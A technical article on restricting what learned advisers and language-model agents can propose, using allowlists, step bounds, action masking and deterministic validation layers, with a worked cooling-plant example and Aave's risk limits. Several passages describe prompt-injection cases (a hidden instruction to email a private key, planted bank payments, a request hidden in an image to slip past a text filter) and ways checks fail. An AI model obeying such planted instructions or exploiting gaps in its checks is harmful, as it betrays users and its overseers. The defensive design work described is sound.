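# Constraining what a learned advisory system can propose: allowlists, step bounds and validation layers

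## What an advisory system proposes, and where its proposals can be restricted

A learned advisory system is software that uses a model trained on past cases to turn data into recommendations. It may suggest a drug dose in a hospital, a credit limit at a bank, a set point in a factory (the value at which a machine should hold a temperature or pressure), or a software action, such as cancelling a booking, at an airline's service desk. A person or another machine then carries out the recommendation. Engineers can restrict these recommendations from outside the model, with rules that people write and can inspect.

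The *adviser* is the learned system, which makes proposals but does not carry them out. A *proposal* is one action, with its parameter values, that the adviser puts forward at one moment. The *action space* is the set of all proposals the adviser can make, and its size varies enormously. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines the AI Clinician, an experimental adviser for treating sepsis that chooses among 25 actions. These actions set the doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) cites a figure of 1,837,080 actions for the computer game Dota 2 and points out that an action picked at random from a space that large will usually be against the rules.

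Operators may carry out a system's proposals at first and later let the system act directly. Google's data-centre cooling system first made recommendations that operators implemented by hand, then moved to direct control, with a local control system verifying each action (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

### One proposal, from data to effect

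The example throughout is an invented cooling plant that chills water and pumps it through a room full of machines. Every 15 minutes, an adviser reads the sensors and proposes a water temperature. Warmer water takes less electricity to chill but carries less heat out of the room. The operators allow water temperatures from 6 to 10 °C and a change of at most 0.5 °C per proposal. The room must stay at or below 27 °C. The water is now at 8.4 °C, the room is at 26.5 °C, and the adviser proposes 9.2 °C.

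Before that number reaches the valves, it goes to a *validation layer*, a separate component that checks every proposal the adviser makes. If a proposal passes, it goes to whoever or whatever acts on it, which is a controller in this plant but might be a nurse at an infusion pump in a hospital. A log records every proposal, including refused ones, along with the data, the decision and the result.

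*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes the same path for software agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose tools. The steps are propose, decide and execute. The model picks an action from a finite vocabulary. A checker that contains no language model returns "allow" or "deny". A trusted adapter then translates an allowed action into a real command, so the model never issues the command itself.

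The deciding step is small enough to write as a function. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, who studied checks of this kind for an airline's service agent, give it as

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

For the cooling plant, the tool is "set water temperature", the argument is 9.2, and the state includes the current value, 8.4, which is needed to calculate the step size. The function is read-only. When it rejects a call, it returns a reason that the agent can use to plan again.

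### The kinds of limit

| Term | Meaning | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | An explicit list of permitted actions; the system refuses whatever is not on it | The guest list at a door |
| Range | The lowest and highest value a parameter may ever take | An oven dial that runs from 50 to 250 °C |
| Step bound | The largest change to a parameter accepted in a single proposal | A lease that caps any one rent rise at 3% |
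| Waiting time | The shortest permitted interval between two changes to the same parameter | A website that lets members change their display name once a month |
| Validation layer | A component separate from the adviser that checks every proposal before it takes effect | A pharmacist who reads each prescription before handing over the medicine |
| Hard limit | A limit that the adviser and its ordinary user cannot override | A lift that will not move when overloaded |
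| Soft limit | A limit that raises a warning which the user may override | A mail program that warns of a missing attachment, then sends on a second click |
| Adjustable limit | A limit whose value authorised people may change through a set procedure | A daily cash limit that the bank raises after an identity check |

These terms overlap. A range or a step bound sets which values are acceptable, "hard" and "soft" describe what an ordinary user can do about a breach, and "adjustable" describes whether anyone can change the limit. A limit can be both hard and adjustable. For example, a customer at a cash machine cannot exceed the withdrawal limit, but the bank can raise it.

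In the cooling plant, the proposed 9.2 °C is within the allowed range of 6 to 10 °C. But the step from 8.4 to 9.2 °C is 0.8 °C, which exceeds the step bound of 0.5 °C, and that one failure is enough to keep the proposal from taking effect.

### Why a penalty in training is not enough

Designers can build safety into an advisory system while the model learns, by limiting the actions it may choose from, or by checking its output. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, so a designer can discourage bad actions by subtracting reward for them.

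Festor and colleagues added a penalty for hazardous decisions to the AI Clinician, which had learned from the records of intensive-care patients with a reward that depended on survival at 90 days. They defined four such decisions, for instance giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each, chosen by trial and error. Doctors had taken one of the four decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 data points in the records. The original adviser recommended one at 20,079 and the retrained adviser at 18,929. The penalty therefore reduced the adviser's hazardous recommendations by about 6% but did not rule them out. Some of those that remained may have been defensible, because doctors occasionally keep a patient's blood pressure high on purpose and the four definitions do not account for that.

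A program that maximises reward takes a penalised action whenever it expects the action to gain more than the penalty takes away. If the penalty is 30 points and the model estimates that the action is worth 31 points more than the best alternative before the penalty, the program takes the action. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, works out that in a small simulated world a fixed penalty can be sufficient when the possible gain has a ceiling and the penalty is large enough, but not for arbitrary gains. A designer who knows the ceiling can therefore, in principle, set a penalty large enough to prevent the action. But the program acts on the model's estimate of the gain, which may be badly wrong in a situation the training data did not contain.

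*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a further difficulty with penalties. The size of a penalty sets the rate at which performance is traded against safety, but does not specify the level of safety required. Suppose the aim is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. The right answer is *x* = π/6, exactly at the limit. If the requirement is replaced by a penalty, so that the quantity to minimise is cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, no value of the coefficient *c* yields that answer. When *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1, twice the permitted value. When *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which easily meets the requirement but is where cos *x* is highest.

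A suitable coefficient does exist in convex problems, roughly those whose cost surface is a single bowl, but someone still has to find it, and neural network training is rarely convex. Ramirez and colleagues recommend specifying the required level and adjusting the coefficient during training until the model meets it. This seems a clear improvement where a requirement is not negotiable. They also concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, which is what the system uses for every proposal in service.

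Written instructions to a language model have a similar weakness. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding an organisation's rules to the agent's prompt reduced violations inconsistently and did not eliminate them, although the test withheld some facts the agent needed to apply the rules.

### Restricting the menu, or checking the output

A designer can instead remove bad actions from the model's options, a technique known as masking. Huang and Ontañón give an example in which a model scores four actions equally, so each has a probability of 25%. To forbid one action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number before converting the scores into probabilities. The other three actions then have a probability of 33% each, and the forbidden one has a probability of almost zero.

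They compared masks with penalties by training agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. The masked agents averaged a return of 40 on every map, from 4 × 4 squares up to 24 × 24, while no agent trained with penalties averaged more than 0.5 on the largest map. On the smallest map, the heaviest penalty reduced the invalid choices they counted to zero, but the agent harvested nothing. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one mechanism that could produce such results. An agent uses the same parameters in all situations, so without a mask, learning to avoid an action where it is invalid can also suppress that action in situations the agent has not yet visited, where it would be valid.

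Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from agents that had trained with it. On the largest map, the average return fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. The mask had blocked invalid moves, but the agents had not learned to avoid them, so it has to stay in place for as long as the system runs.

Masking requires access to the adviser at the point where it turns scores into a choice, and someone has to work out the permitted set beforehand. A check on the output needs only the finished proposal, so it is the practical option for an adviser bought from a supplier. It also often takes less computation. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that correcting a proposal afterwards requires finding only one safe action, while masking requires finding all of them.

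*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masks and output checks on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. Agents with a mask or a check never broke the safety limits, while agents without either kept breaking them even after training had converged. Both tasks are small, and the guarantee requires a model of the plant that covers everything relevant to safety, because the check uses that model to decide whether an action is safe. When the agent was also penalised each time the check intervened, it earned more reward and needed fewer corrections. It therefore seems sensible to use training to make bad proposals rare and the check to stop those that remain.

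### What the outside check depends on

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If every action passes through the checker, and the checker is deterministic, correct and free of language models, then no output of the model can cause an action that the rules deny. The theorem does not depend on what the model has learned, so it holds even if the adviser is badly trained or an attacker has manipulated it.

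Everything then depends on the conditions. Computer security has long called a checker that meets them a reference monitor. NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, applies the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint. The security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test.

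A reasonable-looking design choice can easily break the "always invoked" guarantee. In the airline system of Reddy and colleagues, a call goes through if its check crashes. They chose this so that faulty code would not block legitimate work, but the guarantee no longer holds when the code fails.

The rules can also be wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules for a deterministic check. One clause told the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The raw extraction turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have started. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline because of structural faults like this one. Compiled rules can be too permissive as well. In a separate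 test, an attacker's calendar entry got through because the compiled rule was weaker than the clause it came from.

Even so, the finished check greatly reduced violations. With the airline's policy in its prompt and no outside check, the agent broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed a record, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of one clause. The check reduced the rate on the strict reading to 2.6%. For a retailer, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A deterministic check can eliminate only the violations that its rules cover.

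### A permitted proposal can still be a bad one

All these controls limit which of the adviser's proposals can be carried out, but a permitted proposal can still be a bad one. Bhattarai and Vu note that a user with permission to send email can send harmful email, and their checker will allow it. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated bank, where attackers had planted payment instructions in material the agent would read. The check refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 trials, the agent sent the planted payment to a payee already in the customer's history, which the policy allows.

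Blocking a wrong action does not supply the right one. Reddy and colleagues' checks raised the share of airline tasks that an inexpensive model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, so more than half still failed. A stronger model's share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single unreplicated run.

The cooling plant has this gap too, because its range and step bound apply only to the water. If the room is at 26.5 °C and its maximum is 27 °C, a proposal could satisfy the range and the step bound and still let the room get too warm.

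## Listing the permitted actions

An allowlist should start from the task, because equipment usually accepts far more commands than the task needs. The control system of the cooling plant might accept forty, including commands that stop the pumps or silence an alarm. The adviser's task is to keep the room at or below 27 °C with as little electricity as possible, and an operator who does this by hand changes only the water temperature. The list therefore needs only that command, and the engineer who writes it does not have to work out which of the other thirty-nine are dangerous.

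For each action, the engineer then declares the *type* of every parameter, such as a number with a unit, a choice from a fixed set, or an identifier that must match an existing record. The engineer also records the worst harm the action could plausibly do and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Parameters | Worst plausible harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set water temperature | Target in °C, to one decimal place | The room overheats and machines fail | The setting, yes; a damaged machine, no |
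| Change nothing | None | A room that is already warming continues to warm | Yes, if the next proposal comes in time |
| Refer to the operator | One of four fixed reasons | The operator answers too late | No, the lost time is gone |

The range from 6 to 10 °C contains 41 temperatures at one decimal place, so this adviser has 46 possible proposals. A reviewer can read the whole list and check whether the task needs each entry.

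Without "change nothing", an adviser would have to propose a change even when the present setting is best. The game agents of Huang and Ontañón have a do-nothing action among their six action types. But doing nothing can be unsafe. One of the hazardous decisions in the sepsis study was to do little or nothing for a patient with low blood pressure. "Refer to a person" gives the adviser a permitted action when no other entry fits, but the designer must also decide what happens until the person answers. In the plant, the water stays at its current setting.

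Some entries need a limit on how often the adviser may use them. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) models a company that switches off its air conditioning to avoid peaks in electricity use. The law allows this three times a day, so the adviser receives the number of remaining uses as part of the state.

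### When something unforeseen comes up

A blocklist names the forbidden actions and permits everything else. It can give the same results as an allowlist for actions that somebody considered in advance, but the two differ on new actions. Suppose a software update gives the plant a command that sends water past the chiller without cooling it. Neither last year's blocklist nor last year's allowlist contains the command, so the adviser can use it from the day of the update under the blocklist, while under the allowlist the validation layer refuses it.

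An allowlist fails by refusing too much. If the update also adds a command that starts a spare chiller, the list will block it even when the room is overheating and nothing else would help. But a refusal leaves a record, and the people it inconveniences usually complain, whereas a gap in a blocklist can go unnoticed until it causes harm. This makes the allowlist the better choice where harm is hard to undo. The case for an allowlist is weaker where a refusal is itself dangerous, and the adviser then especially needs a quick way to reach a person.

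Gaps in a blocklist matter more when an attacker can search for them. Bhattarai and Vu describe an assistant that reads images but is protected by a filter that checks text for dangerous requests. The attacker puts the request in a picture and sends it with a harmless message, so the filter passes the message and the model reads the request in the picture. Any filter that judges content has a version of this problem, because the attacker writes the content. A list of permitted actions applies to what the assistant tries to do, however the request reached it.

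Bhattarai and Vu suggest that the restrictions should block fewer than 5% of harmless actions and reduce the share of tasks completed by less than 10%. They report no measurements against these targets.

### Applying the list inside a learned policy

Some advisers give each action a score and choose according to the scores. A designer with access to that step can mask the forbidden actions there. Suppose a simplified plant adviser has three actions: raise the water temperature by 0.5 °C, with a score of 2; change nothing, with a score of 1; and lower it by 0.5 °C, with a score of 0. The softmax function turns the scores *l* into probabilities *p*:

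*p*ᵢ = exp(*l*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ)

The water is already at 10 °C, so raising the temperature would take it outside the permitted range. The program sets the score for "raise" to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, that action adds nothing to the total, and the program divides the other two terms by this smaller total.

| Action | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Masked score | exp(score) | New probability |
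|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| Lower | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1 | | 3.72 | 1 |

"Change nothing" is 2.72 times as probable as "lower" both before and after masking. Masking therefore preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted actions, whereas projection, discussed in a later section, replaces a refused action with the nearest permitted one.

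Many programs mask a forbidden action by setting its score to a huge negative number instead of minus infinity. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on obstacle avoidance, notes that masking needs at least one permitted action. If a mask forbids all three available actions and gives them the same huge negative score, the softmax assigns each a probability of one third, and the program picks a forbidden action at random. With minus infinity, the program divides zero by zero. Keeping one entry that no mask can remove, such as "refer to the operator", prevents both faults.

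The mask also changes what the adviser learns. Suppose the program picks "change nothing" and the result is better than expected. The training step then pushes the three scores in proportion to 0, +0.27 and −0.27, so it does not push the score for "raise". *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that a permitted action loses score if it turns out badly, while a forbidden one does not. In the example, "raise" would still have the highest score without the mask. This helps explain why Huang and Ontañón's agents went back to invalid moves when the mask was removed.

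The training step has to use the masked probabilities too. When Huang and Ontañón masked the choice of action but calculated the training step from the unmasked probabilities, agents on the largest map needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when both used the masked probabilities.

Several rules may each supply a mask. Stappert and colleagues write a mask as a function *m*(*a*, *s*), which is 1 if action *a* is permitted in state *s* and 0 otherwise, and they combine masks in two ways. Under a strict combination, an action must have a 1 from every mask. Under a ranked combination, only the higher-ranked mask applies if it forbids any action; otherwise, the lower-ranked mask applies. Ranking is unsuitable for safety limits, because an action that the lower-ranked mask forbids becomes available whenever the higher-ranked mask forbids only other actions. In their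 paint-shop example, they use the strict combination to exclude invalid actions and rank only the masks that steer the policy towards good moves.

Steering masks can help a lot or do damage. In the air-conditioning problem, a policy trained without a mask did not keep the load below its limit on any of 100 simulated days. With a mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was close to the limit, the policy succeeded on every day with perfect forecasts and on 34% of days with the least accurate ones.

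In a stock-ordering problem with variable delivery times, the masks forced orders towards the figure from a standard formula. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item, the masks reduced the average cost from 8.31 to between 7.93 and 8.11. When the two costs were equal, the formula was a poor guide and the masks raised the average cost from 3.27 to between 3.56 and 3.79. It therefore seems wise to keep rules of thumb out of the list that prevents harm, so that engineers can remove a rule of thumb without changing that list.

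### A finite list for a language model

A language model usually writes its proposal as text, without a score for each permitted action, so the list has to apply to the finished proposal. Bhattarai and Vu define such a list as a finite set of action types 𝒜, a type system 𝒯 for the parameters, a set of policy rules, and an authorisation function

σ: 𝒜 × 𝒯 × Context → {allow, deny}.

The context includes the user's identity, the session, and labels that record where each piece of data came from. The sample list for a research assistant has six actions: retrieve documents, read a document, summarise a document, write to memory, send an email, and declassify, which releases confidential material for wider use.

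If σ meets the theorem's conditions, set out in the previous section, the system never executes an action that σ denies. For example, hidden text in a downloaded document might contain an instruction to email the user's private key to an attacker. The model may well propose that email, but σ denies it because the key is labelled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it. The finite list also ensures that the system never executes an action outside 𝒜, whatever the model outputs.

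Bhattarai and Vu list five parts that must be correct for these guarantees to hold: the parser that reads proposals, the rule engine, the component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters that turn actions into commands, and the log.

The theorem leaves room for harmful permitted actions, and it also does not cover text that a person reads. Bhattarai and Vu note that the model may still suggest an unsafe action in words, though the system will not execute it. Blocking execution is usually enough for a software agent. But if a nurse carries out an adviser's proposals, the text on the screen is the proposal, so the validation layer has to check it before it is shown.

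The function σ also cannot determine safety in general and can only enforce rules that people have written. Bhattarai and Vu relate determining safety in general to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No single procedure can answer that for all programs.

### Entries that permit too much

An entry can be so general that the list permits almost anything. "Run a database command" covers both reading one record and deleting all of them. "Cancel order" looks narrower but can still be too broad. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel whatever is still cancellable in an order for a phone and a phone case. The phone has arrived and the case has not shipped. The correct action cancels only the case and refunds 35 through the customer's original split payment. A bare "cancel order" entry doesn't specify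 the item, the refund amount or the payment method. A reviewer can find overly broad entries by imagining each one with the worst values that its parameter types allow.

Critics object that finite lists are too restrictive for real work. Bhattarai and Vu reply that the deployer can add any legitimate action, as long as nobody adds free-form execution. This is a fair answer for stable tasks, but every new kind of request must wait until someone writes an entry for it.

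Free-text parameters cause a related problem. The body field of the email action in the sample list can hold a confidential file or a false claim. The data labels help with the confidential file, because σ checks where the content came from regardless of how it is worded, but they do nothing about a false claim. Bhattarai and Vu do not claim that their system can clean arbitrary text perfectly. It is safest to avoid free text where a fixed choice will do. The plant's "refer to the operator" action takes one of four reasons because a faulty adviser could use a text box to tell the operator to ignore an alarm.

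Actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. For example, a system that can read documents and send email can leak a confidential file. Bhattarai and Vu identify the dangerous combination as untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to act outside the system. One of their sample rules blocks the system from reading confidential material when the most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms the action. As worded, the rule might stop applying if a trusted message arrived after the attacker's document. A rule that applied after any untrusted input in the session would close that gap but would also block more legitimate work.

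The same thing can happen in the cooling plant if an engineer adds pump speed to the list. Slower pumps, like warmer water, remove less heat from the room. The room may tolerate either change but not both. A short list makes such combinations easier to find. Six actions make 36 ordered pairs, which a reviewer can check one by one, while sixty actions make 3,600.

### Permitted actions with unlisted effects

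A permitted action may do more than its entry describes. In the main example of Zhang and colleagues, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends exactly that command and the database reports success. But a trigger in the database, a stored rule that runs automatically when a record changes, also creates a notification that nobody approved. Checking the command does not reveal this, because the command is correct.

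The EffectMatch system checks a database command by its result. Before the command runs, the application specifies *A*, the complete set of lasting changes that it approves. The database then runs the command in a transaction that it can still cancel. EffectMatch collects the changes that the command made, *E*, and compares the two sets, counting repeated changes separately. If *E* = *A*, the database saves the changes. If the sets differ, or if EffectMatch cannot confirm that it has found every change, the database cancels the transaction.

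No check of the command alone could do the same job. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases, each with one clean case and one with a hidden effect. The information available before execution was identical within each pair, so an approver relying on it must treat both cases alike. An approver who admits *x* of the clean cases can therefore stop at most 38 − *x* of the hidden effects. A language model in this role admitted 8 clean cases and stopped 30 hidden effects. Comparing the results after execution separated all 38 pairs correctly.

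The largest experiment used 206 public business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers replayed each task's tool calls unaltered, then with a write to the records left out, then with a write duplicated. They ran every version three times, so each figure in the table comes from 618 runs. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler safeguard that discards all changes whenever a tool reports an error.

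| Version of the task | Outcome counted | Direct execution | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct result saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Write left out | Wrong result saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Write duplicated | Wrong result saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Direct execution did not always save a wrong result, because some alterations did not change the final records. The simpler safeguard also discarded 21 correct results from runs that had recovered from an error.

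The approved outcomes for these 206 tasks came from recorded clean runs of the same tasks, so the experiment shows that the comparison works once someone has supplied the right answer. A smaller test addressed the harder question of whether people can write that answer in advance. For 12 of the business tasks, the researchers worked out the approved outcome beforehand from the request, the initial records and the business rules. EffectMatch saved all 36 clean runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result.

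The closest comparison with an allowlist comes from three database tasks, in which a rule checked the type of write and the table it affected. The rule stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command, but none of the 27 runs in which triggers altered the result. EffectMatch stopped all 27 of those runs.

The researchers planted all these faults, so the figures do not measure how often hidden effects occur in real systems. EffectMatch also needs to hold a change before it becomes final. If a payment has already gone to another company, the system can only detect the mismatch and stop the steps that depend on it. The same limit applies to a cooling plant, where nobody can cancel the heat that has already built up in a room. A complete approved outcome takes much more work to write than a list entry, although the check itself added only about a millisecond to a typical task.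 Writing one is probably worth the effort mainly for actions that the harm record marks as serious.

### Lists generated from an agent's own experience

Writing rules by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them from records of an agent's mistakes. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents in simulated environments. One of these is ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory where an episode can end immediately if the agent selects the object under test before the thermometer. A language model reviews records of failed and successful runs and fills in a form for a new rule, choosing from six kinds, such as "this action must come before that one". A fixed program then turns the form into a deterministic check.

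These rules remove actions from a list that the environment supplies, so they act as a blocklist over a finite action space. Any action that has never appeared in a recorded failure remains available.

The share of episodes with a violation fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the agents received the same lessons as text in the prompt, the rates were 70% and 39%. The fall to almost nothing was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted violations with the same check that blocked them. The task scores are better evidence that the rules were useful. They rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop, although the agent still completed only 37% of the ScienceWorld tasks.

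Generated rules can easily block useful actions. In an early trial by Zhao and colleagues, a rule generated only from failed runs would have interfered with 61.4% of successful runs. They now generate rules from both failed and successful runs, and replay each candidate over recorded runs before accepting it. An accepted rule must block at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs. It may block at most 15% of the actions that had an effect, and its block rate over successful runs may not exceed 10%. On runs held out from this process, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for accepted candidates and 23.1% for rejected ones. These tolerances may suit a simulated shop, but an adviser that sets drug doses would need much tighter ones.

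Rules that pass individual tests also need to be tested together. When Zhao and colleagues combined many accepted rules with overlapping scopes, the share of actions blocked rose from 35% to 51%, and in 37% of episodes the rules blocked more than half of the agent's attempted actions.

The generating process can produce different rules from the same evidence. Across three runs on identical evidence, it produced the same kinds of rule for only 2 of 20 task types, though the finished checks agreed on 86% of individual decisions. Reviewers should therefore approve the specific rules that will run, not just the process that generates them.

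*Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) describes Life-Harness, a system that generates action checks and other aids from training runs. It keeps a change only if the change improves accuracy on the same batch of tasks, and it freezes the aids before using them on new tasks. The frozen aids improved results in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment. But accuracy is a poor test for a safety rule. A check that prevents a rare disaster does not improve accuracy on a batch in which the disaster never occurs, so this procedure would discard it.

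Learning rules from failures also means that the failures must happen first. A simulated laboratory can produce thousands of them without hurting anyone, but a hospital cannot wait for patients to come to harm before it forbids an action. Generated rules are therefore best used to tighten a list that people have already written from the task and the record of past harm. They can catch repeated mistakes that nobody thought to forbid.

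## Setting ranges, step sizes and waiting times

An allowlist entry such as "set water temperature" doesn't specify which temperatures the adviser may set or how quickly it may change them. Engineers limit the temperatures with a range, and the rate of change with a step bound and a waiting time.

A range, a step bound and a waiting time cannot replace one another. With only a range, the plant's adviser could take the water from 6 to 10 °C in a single proposal. With a step bound of 0.5 °C but no waiting time, a faulty adviser could make the same change in a minute by sending eight proposals. With that step bound and a waiting time of 15 minutes but no range, the water could warm by 2 °C an hour until someone noticed.

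The waiting time also lets the effect of one change reach the sensors before the next change. A room full of machines warms slowly, so a reading taken one minute after a change shows almost nothing about its effect. An adviser that could act on that reading could raise the water temperature several times before the first change had affected the room.

A step bound is useful mainly when a value is safe at some times and unsafe at others. Water at 10 °C may cool the room enough at night, when half the machines are idle, but not in the afternoon. If 10 °C were cold enough at all hours, the allowed range alone would protect the room.

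### How large a step can be

Suppose the adviser develops a fault, and every proposal moves the temperature in the wrong direction by the largest permitted step, *s*. Let *D* be the time from the first wrong change until somebody has detected the error and reversed it, and let *d* be the waiting time. *E* is the tolerable excursion, meaning the largest departure from the right value that the plant can stand for that long. The wrong changes take effect at times 0, *d*, 2*d* and so on. The number that fit into *D* is *D*/*d* rounded down, plus one for the change at time 0. Their total must not exceed *E*:

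*s* × (⌊*D*/*d*⌋ + 1) ≤ *E*

In the cooling plant, the room alarm sounds about 25 minutes after a wrong change, and the operator needs up to 15 minutes to answer it and reset the water, so *D* is 40 minutes. The waiting time *d* is 15 minutes. The system can therefore make three wrong changes before the reset, at 0, 15 and 30 minutes (40/15 rounded down, plus one). If the room can tolerate water that is 1.5 °C too warm for that long, each step may be at most 0.5 °C. An engineer who forgot the change at time 0 would set the limit at 0.75 °C, and the water could become 2.25 °C too warm.

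Other waiting times give other steps. The table rounds each step down to one decimal place, because the plant's settings have only one.

| Waiting time | Wrong changes before reversal | Largest step | Time from first to last step when going from 6 to 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 | 0.1 °C | 195 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 0.3 °C | 130 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 0.5 °C | 105 minutes |
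| 25 minutes | 2 | 0.7 °C | 125 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 1 | 1.5 °C | 90 minutes |

Every row satisfies the rule, so the engineer has to choose among them. The 45-minute row crosses the range fastest, but the adviser could not make another change for 45 minutes after each one, even if the load in the room doubled. Fifteen minutes looks like a fair compromise. A better alarm would help more than any of these choices. If it let operators detect and reverse an error within 14 minutes, the adviser could make only one wrong change in that time, and the step could be 1.5 °C with the 15-minute waiting time.

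The rule assumes that the operator can reverse the error at once. If the operator also had to move in steps of 0.5 °C, 15 minutes apart, undoing a 1.5 °C error would take three steps and another half hour. The waiting time also applies after a wrong change, so it delays the correction. Either the operator needs an exemption from both limits, or *D* has to include the extra time.

*D* should also be a pessimistic figure, taken from the night shift rather than from the afternoon, when three engineers are at their desks. Some errors have no *D*. If a room sensor slowly drifts low, the adviser may raise the water temperature by 0.1 °C a week without setting off an alarm. The range stops that rise, which no step bound would do.

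### The limits on Aave's Risk Steward

Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, publishes the bounds it places on proposals, and each change leaves a public record. Its users deposit cryptocurrency for others to borrow, and borrowers pledge other cryptocurrency as collateral. Holders of Aave's own token vote on its rules. A full vote is slow, so they have also authorised a program called the Risk Steward, which lets a risk-management firm change certain settings without a vote if each change stays within fixed bounds. Chaos Labs had this role at first. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) mentions that Chaos Labs has since left, and LlamaRisk, another risk firm, now publishes the proposals.

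People make some of the proposals and an automated engine makes others. Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation* describes one engine as "algorithmic, simulation-based assessments". (The prefix ARFC marks a draft that Aave's community discusses before a vote.) Nobody has shown that the engine is a trained network, so Aave may not be an example of a learned adviser. Its bounds are still instructive because they work the same way whatever produces the proposal.

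BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, written by the program's developers, defines two limits for each setting, a waiting time called minDelay and a step bound called maxPercentChange. An *absolute* step bound limits the difference between the old and new values, so a setting at 65% with a bound of 5 percentage points can move to anything from 60% to 70%. A *relative* step bound limits the change as a share of the current value, so a cap of 1,000,000 with a bound of 50% can move to anything from 500,000 to 1,500,000.

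The name maxPercentChange is easy to misread because both absolute and relative bounds can be written as percentages. For an interest rate set to 8%, an absolute bound of "4%" allows a rise to 12%, while a relative bound of "4%" allows a rise to only 8.32%. A relative bound also allows only tiny changes when a setting is near zero and none when it is at zero, so an absolute bound is better for an interest rate that may start at zero.

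The next table gives the limits as of June 2026 and a proposed change to the waiting times. Limits given in "points" are absolute bounds in percentage points.

| Setting | What it controls | Largest single change | Waiting time | Proposed waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply cap and borrow cap | The most of an asset that users may deposit or borrow | 100% of current value | 72 hours | 36 hours |
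| Base rate and Slope1 | Interest at ordinary levels of borrowing | 1 point | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Slope2 | Extra interest when nearly all deposits are out on loan | 20 points | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Optimal usage ratio | The share of deposits on loan at which Slope2 begins to apply | 3 points | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Loan-to-value | How much a user may borrow against collateral | 0.5 points | 72 hours | Unchanged |
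| Liquidation threshold | The debt, as a share of collateral, beyond which others may seize collateral | 0.5 points, or 0.1 in a special mode for closely related assets | 72 hours | Unchanged |
| Liquidation bonus | The reward for whoever repays such a debt | 0.5 points | 72 hours | Unchanged |
| Price cap, staking tokens | A ceiling on the price that Aave accepts | 5% of current value | 72 hours | Unchanged |
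| Price cap, stablecoins | The same, for tokens that track a currency | 0.5% of current value | 72 hours | Unchanged |
| Pendle discount rate | The discount on tokens that mature on a fixed date | 2.5 points | 48 hours | Unchanged |

Collateral settings have some of the smallest steps because a change affects existing loans. Aave calculates a *health factor* for each borrower, which is the value of the collateral times the liquidation threshold, divided by the debt. If it falls below 1, other users may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* notice of 22 July 2026 gives a median health factor of 1.02 for the twenty largest depositors of one token.

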